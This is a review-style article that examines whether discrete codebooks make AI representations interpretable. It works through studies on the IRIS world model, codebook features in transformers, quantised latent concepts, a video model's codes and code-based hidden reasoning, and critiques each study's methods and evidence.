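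The world model has two parts. A VQ-VAE turns each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a 4 by 4 grid of codes, chosen from a codebook of 512 entries. Each code carries at most 9 bits, so a frame shrinks from 98,304 bits to at most 144. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the codes of the next frame one at a time, based on the codes and actions of up to 20 time steps. It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends. The VQ-VAE's decoder turns the predicted codes into a picture, and the part of the agent that chooses actions receives only this picture. During real play, each frame also goes through the VQ-VAE before it reaches that part.

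The agent therefore can't react to anything the codes leave out. In the game Alien, reconstructions from 16 codes per frame often lacked the player's character, and a person reading those codes probably wouldn't have found it either. The character reappeared with 64 codes per frame. In BankHeist, going from 16 to 64 codes raised the average score from 53 to 283.

Micheli and colleagues call the codes a "symbolic language", and IRIS stands for "Imagination with auto-Regression over an Inner Speech". But they designed this language to help the agent learn quickly, not for people to read.

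### Matching codes to parts of the picture

Eaton and colleagues trained an unmodified IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They recorded 127,434 steps from 714 episodes, which contain about two million codes at 16 per frame. They then looked for the part of the picture that belonged to each code:

1. They masked the other codes in the frame and applied Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a network's activations and gradients to estimate which image regions matter. This gave a heatmap for each code.
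2. They cut out the regions with high values and discarded very small ones.
3. They passed each crop through ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. Its last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists.
4. For each code, they averaged these lists and calculated how similar the crops were to the average, using cosine similarity.

If a code always marks water, all its crops should show water and the score should be close to 1. The baseline is the same score for randomly chosen crops, averaged over ten trials.

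Most codes scored about the same as the random crops, and only a few stood out. The researchers also plotted the crops of the ten highest-scoring codes among those with at least 500 crops. The crops formed clear clusters for only a few of these codes, and for some they formed several, which suggests that those codes have more than one meaning.

The crops showed a similar pattern. Code 0 mostly marked stone, code 360 grass and code 192 water, while code 46 marked the numbers in the player's inventory. There were exceptions even among these, including two of the eight crops shown for code 192. Eaton and colleagues found only a few other codes nearly as consistent as those for stone, grass and water.

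A few readable codes don't explain much of the game, because even the most common code accounted for just over 1% of all uses. The researchers therefore checked whether pairs of codes were easier to read. In the two most frequent pairs, each code's crops were extremely consistent. But one pair occurred in only one episode, where successive frames look alike anyway, and each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of the observations.

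### Why one object need not have one code

Eaton and colleagues' explanation starts with the training loss. The VQ-VAE has to reconstruct the whole frame from all 16 codes together, so the loss doesn't depend on which code holds which information. The encoder is also deep enough for each output to depend on the whole frame. A code in the top left cell can therefore store something about a cow at the bottom right, or part of the information about several objects. A Crafter frame shows dozens of map squares, so 16 codes could not give every object its own code even if the training encouraged it.

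This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't test it. One could train a second version in which each encoder output depends on only one patch of the frame. If the explanation is right, that version's codes should be more consistent.

### Weaknesses of the study

The biggest problem is that 90% of the heatmaps were completely empty. Eaton and colleagues dropped them without explaining why there were so many, and based their analysis on the remaining 205,231. Grad-CAM usually sets negative contributions to zero, so an empty heatmap may belong to a code that did affect the picture. We can't tell from the study whether the dropped codes were more or less consistent than the others.

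ResNet50 may also be a poor measure of consistency, because it was trained on photographs and Crafter's images are small, blocky drawings. If the network can't distinguish the game's textures well, even a perfectly consistent code may score little better than random crops. However, it did identify some consistent codes, and the crops for most of the others looked mixed to the researchers too, so the network can't be the whole reason for the low scores.

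The score also depends on the number of crops. A code with a single crop scores 1, because the crop is its own average. If every pair of crops has a similarity of 0.5, a code with four crops scores 0.79 and one with 400 scores 0.71, although both are equally consistent. This effect raises the scores of rare codes, so it can't explain why most codes scored so low, but it may have inflated some of the highest scores.

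Finally, the experiment covers one agent in one game, and IRIS is probably one of the easier agents to interpret. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a different discrete design, DreamerV2, which uses 32 categorical variables with 32 values each. Its codes depend on earlier frames and actions as well as the current frame, whereas IRIS encodes each frame separately. Lu (2025), in *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, expected IRIS's codes to be more interpretable for this reason.

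### Insufficient alone, or fundamentally insufficient

Eaton and colleagues report three failures: the codes are inconsistent, nothing guarantees that they are unique, and quantisation has a limited impact on disentanglement. They measured only the inconsistency. The lack of a guarantee follows from the training loss, and they didn't count how many codes shared a meaning. To measure the impact of quantisation, they would have needed to compare IRIS with a similar model without a codebook.

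The paper draws two conclusions, the first much better supported than the second. The first is that quantisation alone is not enough to make a world model interpretable. One clear counterexample is enough to support this, and IRIS is a fairly convincing one despite the empty heatmaps. The second is that quantisation "may be fundamentally insufficient". If this means that a codebook never produces readable codes without extra help, one model in one game can't establish it. Some speech codes learned without labels predict phonemes quite well, and even IRIS learned a code for grass.

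Eaton and colleagues suspect that codes also have to be aligned with meanings during training. Their experiment gives a reason to try this but doesn't show that it would work.

### The same agent on Atari games

Lu's bachelor's thesis compared IRIS's codes with the true positions of objects, which Eaton and colleagues had not done. Lu trained IRIS on four Atari games and read the positions from the emulator's memory. Lu hypothesized that each property of an object, such as the ball's position, depends on the codes in a fixed set of grid cells.

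Lu tested this in two ways. The first was to group similar codebook entries into clusters and compare frames that differed in only one property. If the code in a cell often switched to another cluster, the cell counted as relevant. In the second test, a random forest predicted the property from all 16 codes, and Lu measured how much the error grew after shuffling the codes in one cell. The cells have numbers from 0 to 15, row by row:

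| Property | Cells found by clustering | Cells found by forest, all frames | Cells found by forest, selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 | 8 |
| ChopperCommand, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 |
| DemonAttack, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Pong, player | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Pong, opponent | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

The two methods mostly disagreed, and the forest's results varied with the frames it was trained on. The results for Pong make the most sense. Cells 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, where the player's paddle moves, and the opponent's cells are on the left. But neither method is very reliable, because Lu chose the number of clusters by trial and error, and the forest treated the code numbers as ordered when their order has no meaning.

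Lu's experiments with single codes are more informative. Two frames that differed in only one property had different codes in nearly every cell, as expected if each code depends on the whole frame. Placing code 191 in cell 8 of one Breakout frame changed the picture around the paddle. In another frame it also changed the ball, so the effect of a code depended on the other 15 codes.

Lu also gave the decoder 16 codes that had never occurred in the recorded games, and the decoded picture still looked like a normal frame of Breakout. Lu suspects that the decoder produces most of the scene by itself and the codes only add small changes. If so, a paddle in the picture is poor evidence that any particular code stands for a paddle. Lu advises against using an ordinary VQ-VAE to learn symbols for objects.

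Codes that are hard to read one by one can still hold the state of the game when taken together. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear predictors on the internal vectors of IRIS and of DIAMOND, a world model with continuous representations. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictor explains, for the best layer of each model:

| Property | IRIS | DIAMOND |
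|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball's horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Breakout, ball's vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Pong, ball position | 0.97 | 0.98 |

IRIS's encoder alone already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, so most of this information was available before the transformer ran. But DIAMOND did about as well without a codebook. A linear predictor could also recover the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from either model, but in Breakout it could do the same from raw pixels.

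Zhang then pushed IRIS's internal vectors in the directions that the predictors had found, and larger pushes changed the predicted codes more. Zhang takes this as evidence that the transformer uses these directions, but the evidence is fairly weak because a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. A better test would check whether a push in the "ball" direction moves only the ball in the predicted frame.

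Zhang also replaced the code in one cell at a time. In Breakout, replacing the code in the top left cell, which covers part of the score and the bricks, had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. This shows which part of the frame matters for prediction, but not what any of the 512 codes means.

### Codes without a place in the image

In an ordinary VQ-VAE, the same object may get different codes in different places. *Exploration into Translation-Equivariant Image Quantization* (2021) illustrates this with a handwritten 5 whose codes change when it moves across the image. It makes the codebook entries orthogonal (at right angles to one another) so that the codes move with the digit. In a game where a cow can appear anywhere, this would help keep the cow's codes consistent.

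*Investigating Permutation-Invariant Discrete Representation Learning for Spatially Aligned Images* (Stirling, Al-Moubayed and Shum, 2026) introduces PI-VQ, a model that describes an image with an unordered set of codes instead of a grid. The decoder receives no information about their order, so shuffling the codes leaves the picture unchanged. This encourages the model to learn codes for properties of the whole image.

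An unordered set holds less information than a grid, especially if several encoder outputs choose the same code. PI-VQ therefore allows each code only once per image and picks the assignment with the smallest total distance. Suppose two encoder outputs are at 1.0 and 1.2, and the codebook entries are at 1.1 and 2.0. The usual rule would assign both outputs to the entry at 1.1. PI-VQ instead assigns 1.0 to 1.1 and 1.2 to 2.0, because the total distance is 0.9, compared with 1.1 for the reverse assignment. On photographs of faces, with 512 codes per image from a codebook of 4,096, PI-VQ's rule raised the maximum capacity from 614 to 2,221 bits.

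To test whether the codes were meaningful, Stirling and colleagues predicted labels for the faces from the presence or absence of each code. The predictions for gender, happiness and eye make-up were clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, but those for baldness and two of the age groups were hardly better. The predictor could combine thousands of codes, so even the good results don't show that any single code corresponds to a nameable feature.

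It's unclear whether this approach would help an agent like IRIS. All the faces were aligned, with eyes and mouth in roughly the same place, so the model rarely had to represent where something was. In Pong, almost everything depends on where the ball is. An unordered set of codes can record this, but it might need separate codes for "ball at the top left" and "ball at the top right", and the number of codes to name would grow with the number of places. Stirling and colleagues say that the method may capture fine spatial detail poorly, and present it as a complement to ordinary codebooks.

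Recent game-playing agents have kept the grid of codes. *Simulus* (2025) still encodes images with a VQ-VAE. The codes in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) are harder to interpret because they describe the next frame in the context of earlier frames, which a reader would also need to know.

### World models that start with objects

Other researchers separate the objects first and then model how they move. A common method is slot attention, which *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes. The model has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image. If training goes well, each slot represents one object. The competition addresses the problem that Eaton and colleagues identified because it makes the model less likely to spread an object over many vectors. The slots themselves are usually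 continuous, even in systems that also use discrete codes for patches of the image.

Slots can also be inconsistent, since an object may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. The agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) starts each frame with the slots from the previous one to keep the order stable. Its slot model learns only from frames that a random player reached, so it may do poorly on objects from later stages of a game.

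*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) measures how well slots separate objects across whole videos, on the grounds that a world model needs each object to keep its slot over time. This tests for objects more directly than comparing crops for similarity does. However, a slot that follows a cow perfectly would score highly even if nobody could tell from the slot's numbers that the object was a cow.

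People can also supply the objects. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a few annotated frames and an existing model that outlines objects in video. The world model then receives a vector for each object, and the reader knows from the start which object each vector describes. On Atari games, agents given these vectors did better than agents given the outlines, and agents given the outlines did no better than agents without object information. These scores show whether object information helps the agent play, not whether a person can read the rest of its representation.

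NLoTM combines slots with discrete codes and has separate codebooks for properties such as colour. Liu also points to Discrete JEPA, which learns codes by predicting internal representations instead of pixels and uses those codes for symbolic reasoning. Researchers could test Eaton and colleagues' suggestion about alignment by training either kind of model on Crafter and comparing its codes with the game's record of what is on the map. This test would not rely on heatmaps or a network trained on photographs.

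## Codebooks in language and video models

IRIS learned with a codebook from the start, but most language and video models compute only with continuous vectors. Researchers can add codes to such a model after training in two ways. They can put a codebook inside the network and train the network further until it works with the codes. This makes the codes part of the computation but changes the network. Or they can leave the network unchanged and sort its internal vectors, called activations, into codes. These codes describe the original network, but the network doesn't use them.

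In both cases, researchers have checked the codes by description (whether a name fits the examples), prediction (whether the codes predict known labels) and intervention (whether changing a code changes the output as its name suggests).

### Putting codes inside a language model

Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks inside transformers. Each codebook replaces an activation $a$ with the sum of the $k$ codebook vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Suppose $a$ is (3, 4) and $k$ is 2:

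| Code | Codebook vector | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.99 |

Codes 2 and 3 are the most similar to the activation, so the network passes on (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2). It would pass on the same vector if the activation were (6, 8), because cosine similarity ignores length. A code is therefore either on or off.

The codebooks can go on a transformer's attention heads, its feedforward blocks, or both. Attention heads fetch information from earlier in the text, while feedforward blocks process each position separately. A choice of eight codes out of 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can carry 16,384. But if only the attention heads have codebooks, the feedforward blocks still pass on continuous vectors, so the codes don't fully record what the network computes.

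After inserting the codebooks, the researchers trained the whole network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), with an extra loss that kept the codebook vectors close to the activations they replaced. When they instead froze a network with 410 million parameters and trained only the codebooks to reproduce its activations, it predicted 28% of tokens correctly, compared with 46% when the whole network was trained. The codes were evidently a poor substitute for the original activations, and the network had to reorganise itself to use them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are "interpreting a new network rather than the original one", so a code for fire in the new network is weak evidence about how the original represented fire.

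### A machine with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues tested the codes against known states using a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed list of states. Theirs had 100 states and could move from each one to ten others with equal probability. They wrote each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A small transformer received only the digits. To predict them well, it had to learn which pairs of digits form a state and which states can follow each one.

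Some codes were active almost only on the second digit of one particular state. The precision of these codes, meaning the share of a code's uses that fall on its state, averaged 97.1%. The best single neuron for the same task, set to detect the same share of the state's occurrences, averaged 70.5%. Each layer had only 128 neurons for 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with the digit after it. The network therefore had to spread its features over shared neurons (superposition), and the codes separated them again.

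This is a strong result for prediction, but it covers only the codes that the researchers had identified as state codes. They found no pattern in the other codes. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar successors. Such a code may mark what comes next instead of the current state, and someone who named codes only from the current digits would miss this.

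The intervention was equally successful. At 500 random points in the sequences, the researchers replaced the code for the current state with the code for a different state. The network's predictions then shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the new state. The researchers had to change the codes in several feedforward layers at once, because changing a single layer had a much smaller effect.

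However, the network in these tests had lost much of its ability to imitate the machine. The table shows how often different versions produced a transition that the machine allows:

| Location of codebooks | Active codes per codebook | Allowed transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4 |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.7 |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 76.3 |
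| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.5 |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.8 |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version that scored 63.7%. With codebooks in both places, the network needed 128 active codes per codebook to nearly match the original, and a reader would have to interpret all of them together. It would be useful to know whether single codes still match states in the 128-code version.

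### Steering stories and encyclopedia articles

Tamkin and colleagues then added codebooks to two models of ordinary English, a one-layer model trained on children's stories and the 410-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on the attention heads and eight active codes in each, next-token accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% for stories and from 50.5% to 46.7% for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia drop is about as large as the drop from switching to an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codebooks also made text generation 35% to 69% slower.

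Some codes had simple descriptions, such as months after a preposition, years in the 2000s or names beginning with B. A code for fighting was sometimes active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", so a reader has to look at the surrounding words too. To test prediction, the researchers wrote search patterns for codes with simple meanings and checked how well each code matched its pattern. The codes had over 30% higher precision than the best neurons, but the researchers acknowledge that choosing codes that already looked simple may have favoured the codes.

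For the intervention, they looked for codes that marked the topic of a text and switched them on while the model wrote. They either replaced one of the eight active codes in each relevant attention head or replaced all eight with copies of the topic code. These are the percentages of texts that mentioned the topic in the Wikipedia model:

| Topic | No change | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
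|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

In the story model, replacing one code per head raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The codes clearly influence the topic, but the scoring was lenient. A text counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game", and "fireman" would count as a mention of fire.

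The experiment used 16 codes for fire, so the topic did not have a unique code. It also did not compare this method with adding a continuous vector to the activations, another common way to steer a model. The results show that codes can control a topic, but not that they do so better than continuous representations.

### Fitting codes to a frozen language model

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small autoencoder on activations from its last layer. The autoencoder has a VQ-VAE-style codebook of 400 entries. Each code stands for a group of tokens with similar activations, which they call a concept. In news articles, one code grouped the names of baseball players and another the names of football clubs.

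The method was compared with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The tests covered four language models and three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, and detecting toxic comments.

Their intervention removes a concept from the activation that the model uses for its decision. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ the average vector of the concept, the new activation is

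$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

For example, removing the direction $v=(1,0)$ from $h=(3,4)$ leaves (0, 4). A larger change in the model's confidence in its answer means the removed direction mattered more. Removing the codebook's concepts caused the largest change in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but often by a small margin. On toxic comments with the model Qwen, the change was 0.168 for the codebook and 0.167 for hierarchical clustering. The gap was clearer with Llama, at 0.123 for the codebook, 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means.

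This intervention tests whether a direction matters, not whether the concept's name is right. Removing random or unrelated directions would be a useful control, because a direction shared by almost all activations could have a large effect without meaning anything specific. The researchers also subtract the codebook's average vectors from the original activations, even though those vectors come from the autoencoder's encoder. They designed the encoder's space to stay close to the original one, but that doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing in both spaces.

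For the check by description, three language models acted as judges and ranked each method's concepts as explanations of the original model's answers. They received the input, the answer, and up to ten common words or five example sentences for each concept. The codebook had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations. On news with Llama, k-means did much better, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08 for the codebook, but the judges' rankings agreed less there than in any other combination. The judges could assess whether a concept fitted the text, but they had no access to the computation behind the answer. The prompt also had a field for each method's name, which may have affected the rankings.

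The codebook's clearest benefit was lower memory use. It needed 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 activations, compared with 17.5 for k-means. Hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes for only 200,000. This is a practical reason to use a codebook, but not evidence that its groups are easier to interpret. K-means codes are also discrete, so none of these comparisons tests the effect of discreteness itself.

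### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a widely used alternative to codebooks for language models. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes them as turning an activation into a much longer list of features, mostly zeros, and reconstructing the activation from the few that are nonzero. For example, an activation might be reconstructed as 0.8 times a "fire" direction plus 0.3 times a "past tense" direction. *Position* (2025) gives two ways to keep the number of active features small: penalizing their total strength, or setting all but the $K$ strongest to zero.

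Tamkin and colleagues argue that continuous strengths are harder to interpret than discrete codes. If the strength of "fire" rises to 0.52, the network may be more certain that the text is about fire, or the fire may be bigger. Their concern about faintly active neurons also applies to weakly active features. Keeping only the $K$ strongest features reduces the problem of weak activity, but the meaning of a change in strength remains ambiguous. However, a feature's strength can express how negative a film review is, while a codebook would need several codes for different degrees of negativity. Sparse autoencoders also normally leave the network frozen, so researchers can interpret the original network rather than a changed one.

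Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with existing sparse autoencoders for two language models. In one version of the test, they set the strongest feature or the five strongest features to zero and measured the change in the model's confidence:

| Model and task | Codebook concept removed | One feature removed | Five features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.444 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
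| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The codebook had the largest effect in four of the six rows. But Yu and colleagues trained it on the activations from each task, while the sparse autoencoders were trained beforehand for general use. One broad concept may also affect the answer more than one narrow feature because it includes more. The researchers treat the sparse autoencoders as a complementary method, not a direct competitor.

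The codebook does leave fewer units to label. On news text with Qwen, it used 399 codes, while 1,834 different features were each the strongest for some tokens. To isolate the effect of discreteness, one could train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, round its feature strengths to on or off, and measure how the rounding affects interpretability and the model's performance.

### Eight codes for video

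Liu fitted a codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a video. The model doesn't produce pictures, so people can't see what it has learned by looking at its output. Liu froze the model and trained a projection and a codebook of eight entries on 48 short videos of five actions. Five of the eight codes remained in use. With the two other settings Liu tried, nearly all activations got the same code.

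Each video gives 1,568 activations, one for every small patch of the picture over two frames. Liu summarised a video by its most common code and compared pairs of actions. The same code was the most common for all five actions:

| Action | Share of videos by most common code |
|---|---|
| Archery | code 5: 100% |
| Bowling | code 5: 90%, code 4: 10% |
| Marching | code 5: 70%, code 4: 20%, code 3: 10% |

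Kite flying had the same shares as bowling, and high jump the same as archery. This is a check by prediction, and the codes did badly. Telling two equally common actions apart takes 1 bit of information, and Liu reports 0.036 bits for archery and bowling and 0.117 for archery and marching. (The shares in the table imply 0.05 and 0.17 bits, so the reported values seem to use natural logarithms.)

Liu also reports that all the differences are highly significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less, but acknowledges that the tests treated patches of the same video as independent. There were only about ten videos per action, so archery and bowling differ by a single video. If we count each video once, even the difference between archery and marching (none of ten videos against three of ten) has a p-value of 0.21 under Fisher's exact test.

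Liu suggests that the model represents different actions as gradual variations on a common core, but the experiment can't distinguish this from simpler explanations. Eight codes may be too few, as Liu notes, and the most common code in a video may just describe the background. The actions also differ in setting, with archery outdoors and bowling indoors. Liu did not change any codes to see how the model would respond.

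Other video models encode the change between two frames instead of the content of one. One network infers this "latent action" from both frames, and another uses it to predict the second frame from the first. According to *RepWAM* (2026), latent actions make it possible to control generated video without labelled actions, and the LAPA model uses discrete ones to train robots. But discrete codes can lose too much information. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), sparse or noisy continuous latent actions captured a man entering the scene, while discrete ones captured only some of the motion.

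### Turning hidden reasoning into codes

Language models answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, but this takes time. Some newer methods replace the written steps with a few continuous vectors, which is faster but makes the reasoning unreadable. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose using codes that a separate network can translate back into text.

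To make the codes, a text-recognition model compresses images of written solutions to maths problems, and a codebook of 10,000 entries quantises the result. A decoder learns to recover the written solution from the codes. The language model then learns to produce a sequence of codes followed by the answer. The last stage of training rewards it for correct answers and for codes whose translation helps another language model reach the correct answer.

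These are the results for a model with four billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Reasoning before the answer | Average length | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.2 |
| Continuous vectors, earlier method with the best average over four sets of problems | 32 | 37.8 |
| Codes, before the reward stage | 6.3 | 48.0 |
| Codes, after the reward stage | 6.5 | 63.3 |
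| Written text | 127 | 81.2 |

The codes are short and useful, though less accurate than written reasoning. Chang and colleagues also forced the model to stop after four codes, and average accuracy over four sets of problems fell by 12.4 percentage points. This drop suggests that the later codes contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show what any of them means.

Evidence that the translated text reflects the model's computation is much weaker. Accuracy on GSM8K was 63.3% with the reward for useful translations and 59.6% without it. Chang and colleagues conclude that the reward keeps the codes meaningful. But the second language model receives the original problem as well as the translation, so it can sometimes find the answer without using the translation. A useless translation would then still earn the reward.

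The rest of the evidence consists of descriptions of a handful of examples. In one, a runner covers 60 metres per sprint. The arithmetic in the translation is correct (3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540), but the distances are in miles. Another translation changes Eliza's name to Ethan. Chang and colleagues regard these as harmless decoder errors.

A third example, which is harder to dismiss, asks how many years it takes to make a profit on a lemon tree that costs \$90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for \$1.50 each. The model gives the correct answer, 1. The translation multiplies 90 by \$1.50 to get \$135, then multiplies that by 12, and leaves out the number of lemons. These steps don't lead to the answer. Chang and colleagues call this "numerical reconstruction noise" and still conclude that the codes preserve the core mathematical logic. But the model may have found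 the answer in a way that the translation doesn't show, and a reader who trusted the text would then be wrong about how the model solved the problem.

The decoder is a language model trained on maths solutions, so it can write plausible steps even where the codes don't specify them. A person also reads its translation of the whole sequence, and Chang and colleagues don't test whether any single code has a stable meaning. A direct test would change the codes so that the translation gives 70 metres instead of 60, then check whether the model's answer changes from 540 to 630.

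*Thinking Without Words* (2026) also trains a language model to reason in a codebook of reserved tokens. Training starts with written reasoning as a guide, and later the model produces the codes from the question alone. The tokens have no meaning before training, so researchers would have to work out their meanings afterwards, as with VQ-VAE codes.
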